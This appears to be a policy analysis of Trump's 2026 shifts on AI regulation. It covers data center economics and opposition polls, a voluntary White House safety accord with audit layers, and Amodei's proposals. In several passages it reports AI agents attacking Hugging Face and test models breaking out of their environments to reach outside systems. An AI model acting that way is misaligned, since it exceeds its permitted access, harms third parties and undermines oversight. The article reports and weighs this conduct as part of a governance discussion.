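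Baker offers the industry's answer, which is special electricity rates that make data centers pay for the power plants and grid connections they need. In March, Trump held an event for a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" on the same problem. *Trump admits the hyperscalers 'need some PR help'* (Boak and Daly, 2026) records his view of the industry's image. (Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers.) Trump also often points out that AI companies are building their own power plants. That could protect other customers, though the neighbors may still object to the pollution. In July, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted data center power plants from its Acid Rain Program.

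A data center can benefit the country and still hurt the people who live near it. One in Indiana may help an American company stay ahead of a Chinese one, while its neighbors pay more for electricity and get a few hundred jobs. The usual remedy is for the winners to compensate the losers, and calling the losers "backwards" does not compensate them.

### What would guardrails do to the income?

Refusing a data center permit stops construction and the spending on it, unless the company finds another site. A safety rule that requires a company to test a model before release doesn't stop construction, and if it adds only around 1% to the cost of training, as Scott Alexander estimated, it is very unlikely to destroy AI as a source of wealth.

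Pacing could cost much more, because companies that develop models more slowly may need fewer new chips. But customers would keep using existing models, which also need data centers to run. Some of the lost investment would return when companies sped up again.

Technology analyst Gil Luria also suspects regulatory capture. He told Roytburg that the large AI developers can afford the safety teams and lawyers, so rules written with their help could shield them from competition. That would hurt smaller competitors and the customers who benefit from competition.

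Supporters of guardrails argue that a disaster would cost more than guardrails would. Altman wrote on the Saturday before Trump's posts that "pacing will be well worth this cost". Amodei estimated that a swarm of hostile AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Some invented figures help to compare the two. If pacing made companies postpone a quarter of one year's investment in AI computing, about $110 billion, and half of that would have gone to foreign suppliers, American output would fall by about $55 billion. If a serious accident would cost $500 billion, pacing would pay for itself, in money alone, if it cut the chance of the accident by 11 percentage points. A testing rule that cost the whole industry $2 billion would need to cut that chance by only 0.4 points.

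Very little evidence of danger is therefore enough to justify cheap guardrails, but expensive ones require much more. The calculation leaves out the productivity gains that a slowdown would delay, and including them could make pacing look worse. It also leaves out deaths, and no amount of lost investment would be as bad as the extinction that Evan Hubinger fears.

An accident could also turn the public against the whole AI industry, and nuclear power is the usual example. Orders for new American reactors were already falling because of their cost when the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, and fear after the accident helped keep orders low for decades. AI may have less goodwill to lose. Gallup found in March 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, far more than opposed a nuclear plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans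 oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

Trump could fairly reply that safety tests would not win these people over. Guardrails on models might prevent an AI disaster and the public revolt that would follow, but they would do little about the revolt already under way in small towns.

### What people think of data centers

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of Americans opposed "the construction of new data centers in their area", up from 49% in February and March, when the center asked the same question. Of the rest, 14% supported it and 25% neither supported nor opposed it. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026.

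Opposition rose most among Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows it rising from 39% to 54% in about four months, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Trump was therefore disagreeing with most of his own party when he wrote his posts in August.

Other polls range widely:

- A Rasmussen Reports survey of likely voters from 21 to 23 June found 52% opposed and 39% in favor (Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*).
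- A University of Virginia survey of about 3,200 adults asked about a new data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" and found 65% opposed (University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*).
- A mid-August poll for the research service Heatmap Pro found 75% of registered voters opposed, according to TechRadar.

Some of the range comes from wording. In August a poll for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, found majority support for building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support dropped when the purpose was training AI. Support also depends on cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites an earlier Politico poll that found 37% in favor of a local data center and 28% against. Support in that poll fell to 23% if the center added $5 a month to people's energy bills and to 12% if it added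 $50.

The advisory firm Milltown Partners found that only 8% of data center opponents live near one, according to Fortune. That finding and ITIF's suggest that some people object to data centers because they dislike AI. But Annenberg found that heavy AI users oppose a local data center almost as often as people who never use AI (60% against 64%), although they are much more optimistic about the technology.

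The share of Americans who told Annenberg that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, a change too small to be significant. Opposition to data centers surged without a matching rise in demand for AI rules, which is further evidence that Trump was facing two separate movements.

### Too fast, or falling behind?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The polling center AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, two weeks after Trump's posts.

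The events of that month may have changed few minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% already held that view in February, months before Amodei published his essay. The two polls offered different answer choices, so comparing them can't rule out a modest shift.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%, and 39% trusted neither party on the issue.

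Support for guardrails was broad. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% favored independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A week later, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). But it is easy to support safety standards when the question doesn't mention their drawbacks, which are the basis of Trump's argument against them.

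Several pollsters have asked voters to weigh caution against competition with China. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording makes caution attractive because it omits the possibility that a careful country might fall behind.

Napolitan News Service (2026) asked a question closer to Trump's argument in a survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March. Respondents were asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was chosen as the bigger risk by 43%, while 33% chose strict rules and 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk.

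Most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in early April supported stricter AI rules even if they meant potentially giving up the lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The firm's survey a year earlier had also found majority support for keeping the lead and slowing China down, so voters who choose safety are not indifferent to China.

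The poll most favorable to Trump was one Politico released two days after his posts. It found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. His argument about China thus persuades many people who reject his claim that the danger is a hoax.

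However, many of them may be basing their choice on a mistaken belief about which country leads. In June, only 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, and 36% thought China was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Someone who believes China is already winning might think the United States has no time for caution, or that it has no lead to protect. In none of these polls did the pollsters tell respondents how large the US lead was, or how many months a particular rule would take from it.

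## Did Trump keep to this position after September?

Trump kept opposing AI laws after September, but he gave up the idea that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 29 September, fifteen days after his posts, he and six companies signed an agreement on internal safety controls and outside audits. The agreement does not limit how fast companies develop AI. By early November he was saying he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, but he still rejected binding rules.

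### What the companies promised

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's new term for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term. The accord therefore covers the models companies are building now, as well as any future machines that outdo people at nearly everything.

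*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, also met Trump that day, according to an earlier version of the story, *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But Amazon did not sign, although by December it had the best American open-weight model. Microsoft did not sign either.

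The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and after release. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack into other systems.
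2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards.

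The first layer partly fills a gap in Trump's June order, because a company that followed the accord would have to monitor even a prototype it never meant to release, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, auditors work to published standards, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. But the accord had no such standards or penalties when the six companies signed it.

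### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon name someone to oversee it. But the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Duball also noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The commission is the agency best placed to enforce a voluntary commitment, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception.

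A careless company could still be sued. OpenAI was already facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents acting autonomously is no defense. The government could also force a company to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic in June. But neither threat depends on the accord, since both apply equally to companies that never signed it.

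On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The report supports skeptics of self-policing, since it suggests that a company's own safety staff may not be enough. It also suggests that the accord's outer layers could be useful, because it would be harder for executives to withhold warnings from directors who heard directly from safety staff and auditors.

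However, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said on CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

In his November essay, Amodei argues more fully that voluntary promises can work. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

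If he is right, a company that ignored the accord would lose good people to companies that followed it. But recruits and customers would first have to know which companies were following it, and under the accord the auditors report to each company's directors. Amodei has relied on this mechanism for six years and now wants legislation as well.

Outside opinion of the accord was mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs a center on internet and society at Harvard, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race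 itself would reduce the risks.

### From the task force to the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In Trump's first term Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, so he knew the kind of auditing the accord seems to draw on. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration still saw AI mainly as a security problem, as it had in June.

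Trump's remarks that autumn were inconsistent. In early November, around the midterm elections, he said, "I don't mind guardrails", and added the condition about China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China.

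These remarks are compatible if Trump distinguishes guardrails from regulation, which he did not do in September. He would then accept promises, audits and case-by-case intervention, but object to general rules with the force of law.

On 3 December the White House set the accord's first deadlines. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). It is a little odd that the auditors will start work a month before they have standards to audit against, but they can use that month to learn how each company works. The content of the standards matters more than the timing, since a company could easily pass an audit against vague ones.

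### The September claims, one by one

| Claim in September | What Trump later said or did | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads "by a lot" | Repeated it on 29 September | None |
| Whoever wins AI wins | Said there was no "second place" | None |
| New restrictions would ruin American companies | Accepted some guardrails but opposed "robust regulation" | Softened |
| China would not slow down | Said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" | Slightly softened |
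| The boom depends on building fast | Promised never to "stifle" AI | None |
| The danger is a hoax | Signed an accord on hacking, biological and chemical risks | Dropped in practice |
| Existing powers and a strong president are enough | Still relied on existing agencies, but added a task force and deadlines | Softened |

Trump's claim about a hoax changed most. In September he specifically called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. He may still believe that, and the accord does not commit him to any view about extinction. But a company has no reason to monitor whether its models are aligned, or to stop them from hacking other systems, if the danger is imaginary. The accord treats models that act against their makers' wishes as a real problem, whereas in September he wrote mostly about bad people.

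Trump had not entirely abandoned that view. He told reporters at the White House that he believed frontier models would be used for good. When they weren't, he said, "I believe we are going to nab them." This is still a plan for catching criminals, and it would have done little against the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Trump also stopped treating the executives as part of the conspiracy, at least on the day he signed a document with Amodei. He said then that there was "a lot of commonality" among the technology leaders. Two weeks earlier, in September, he had written that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

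Trump still said he judged AI rules by their effect on competition with China, but his standard became less strict. In September he wrote as though any restriction would help only China. In November he treated a guardrail as acceptable unless it left the United States *far behind*.

Taken literally, Trump's condition would allow a lot of regulation. The delay Eli Lifland expected from Amodei's proposed waiting period is about as long as the US lead in models, so even that rule would leave the United States roughly level with China or slightly behind. Trump almost certainly didn't mean to approve such a rule, since he came out against robust regulation soon afterward, but his condition doesn't explain why he would reject it.

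Six American companies accepted the accord's four layers without any matching promise from a Chinese developer. That is hard to reconcile with the September posts, but easy to explain if audits barely slow a company down. Huang said as much after the meeting: "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety."

Trump was less willing to make commitments to China itself. On the day he signed the accord, he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything with Beijing "because we're leading". He hadn't said in his September posts how he would respond if Xi offered to match American restrictions, but this remark suggests that at the end of September he saw the American lead as a reason to turn such an offer down. By late November he was at least willing to announce joint guardrails.

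### Why did he change?

Several explanations are plausible, and the evidence for most of them is circumstantial.

The best-supported explanation is the series of accidents. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four such cases. Mascellino connects these disclosures to the accord's language about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The wording matches the incidents so closely that they very probably shaped the text, though this doesn't show that they changed Trump's mind.

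The obvious political explanation for the accord is the midterm elections, which were five weeks after the signing. Rugaber and colleagues write that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump also said that the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or help reduce energy costs, and predicted that data centers would become "very popular". Those promises would not make AI models safer, so he was plainly thinking about public opinion. But the White House set the accord's deadlines a month after the 3 November vote, which suggests that he wanted more than a campaign gesture.

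The companies' access to Trump is well documented. Their leaders had lunch with him, and he said he would consult the industry before choosing an overseer. It is harder to tell what they persuaded him to do, because they wanted different things. Amodei wanted a slowdown, while Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the idea. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised to, which may explain why all six could sign it.

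The role of Trump's advisers is less clear. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, whom Basu describes as an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Both men were defending the accord after it was made, so their comments show that it suited people who disliked regulation, but not who proposed it.

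The talks with Xi are the most speculative explanation. Xi had left the United States four days before the signing, and the accord provides for outside audits of American companies, which was one of the conditions for AI cooperation that Chinese state television published. However, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, which counts against the idea that he signed the accord to satisfy Beijing. The summit in Shenzhen better explains his milder language in November, since it gave him a diplomatic reason to sound cooperative.

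### Light touch, or the guardrails he had rejected?

There is a good case that Trump's policy never changed. The accord consists only of voluntary commitments, which are a normal part of light-touch regulation. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and earlier on the day of the signing he again refused to support calls for guardrails. On this reading, he formally recognized what the companies were already doing.

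The case that Trump moved away from this position starts with what people had asked for in September. As a first step, Amodei wanted outsiders inside each company to check its safety work, and later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". By December a government task force was setting dates and minimum standards were on the way. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might well hesitate to ignore them.

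Trump kept to part of this position. He had rejected guardrails in general, but then accepted the least demanding kind, an agreement among companies to submit to audits. He changed his mind about whether such checks were needed, but still opposed requiring them by law or slowing AI development.

Amodei's November essay gives a good idea of how much Trump still refused. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord "a start" when he signed it. Two months later, he proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier.

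The accord nearly meets the first two in substance, since companies must look for dangerous capabilities and let an outsider check their controls. It only partly meets the third, because an auditor under the accord must judge whether the controls work, while an embedded evaluator has roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic gave six METR staff that kind of access in October and cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

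The accord contains nothing corresponding to the last two principles. A company could pass every audit and still immediately use each new model to build the next one, which Amodei's proposed waiting period would forbid.

Even the first three principles would be a large step for Trump, because Amodei wants to make them compulsory. Congress would also have to agree. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, told reporters after the White House meeting that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier AI proposals, and that consensus was "elusive".
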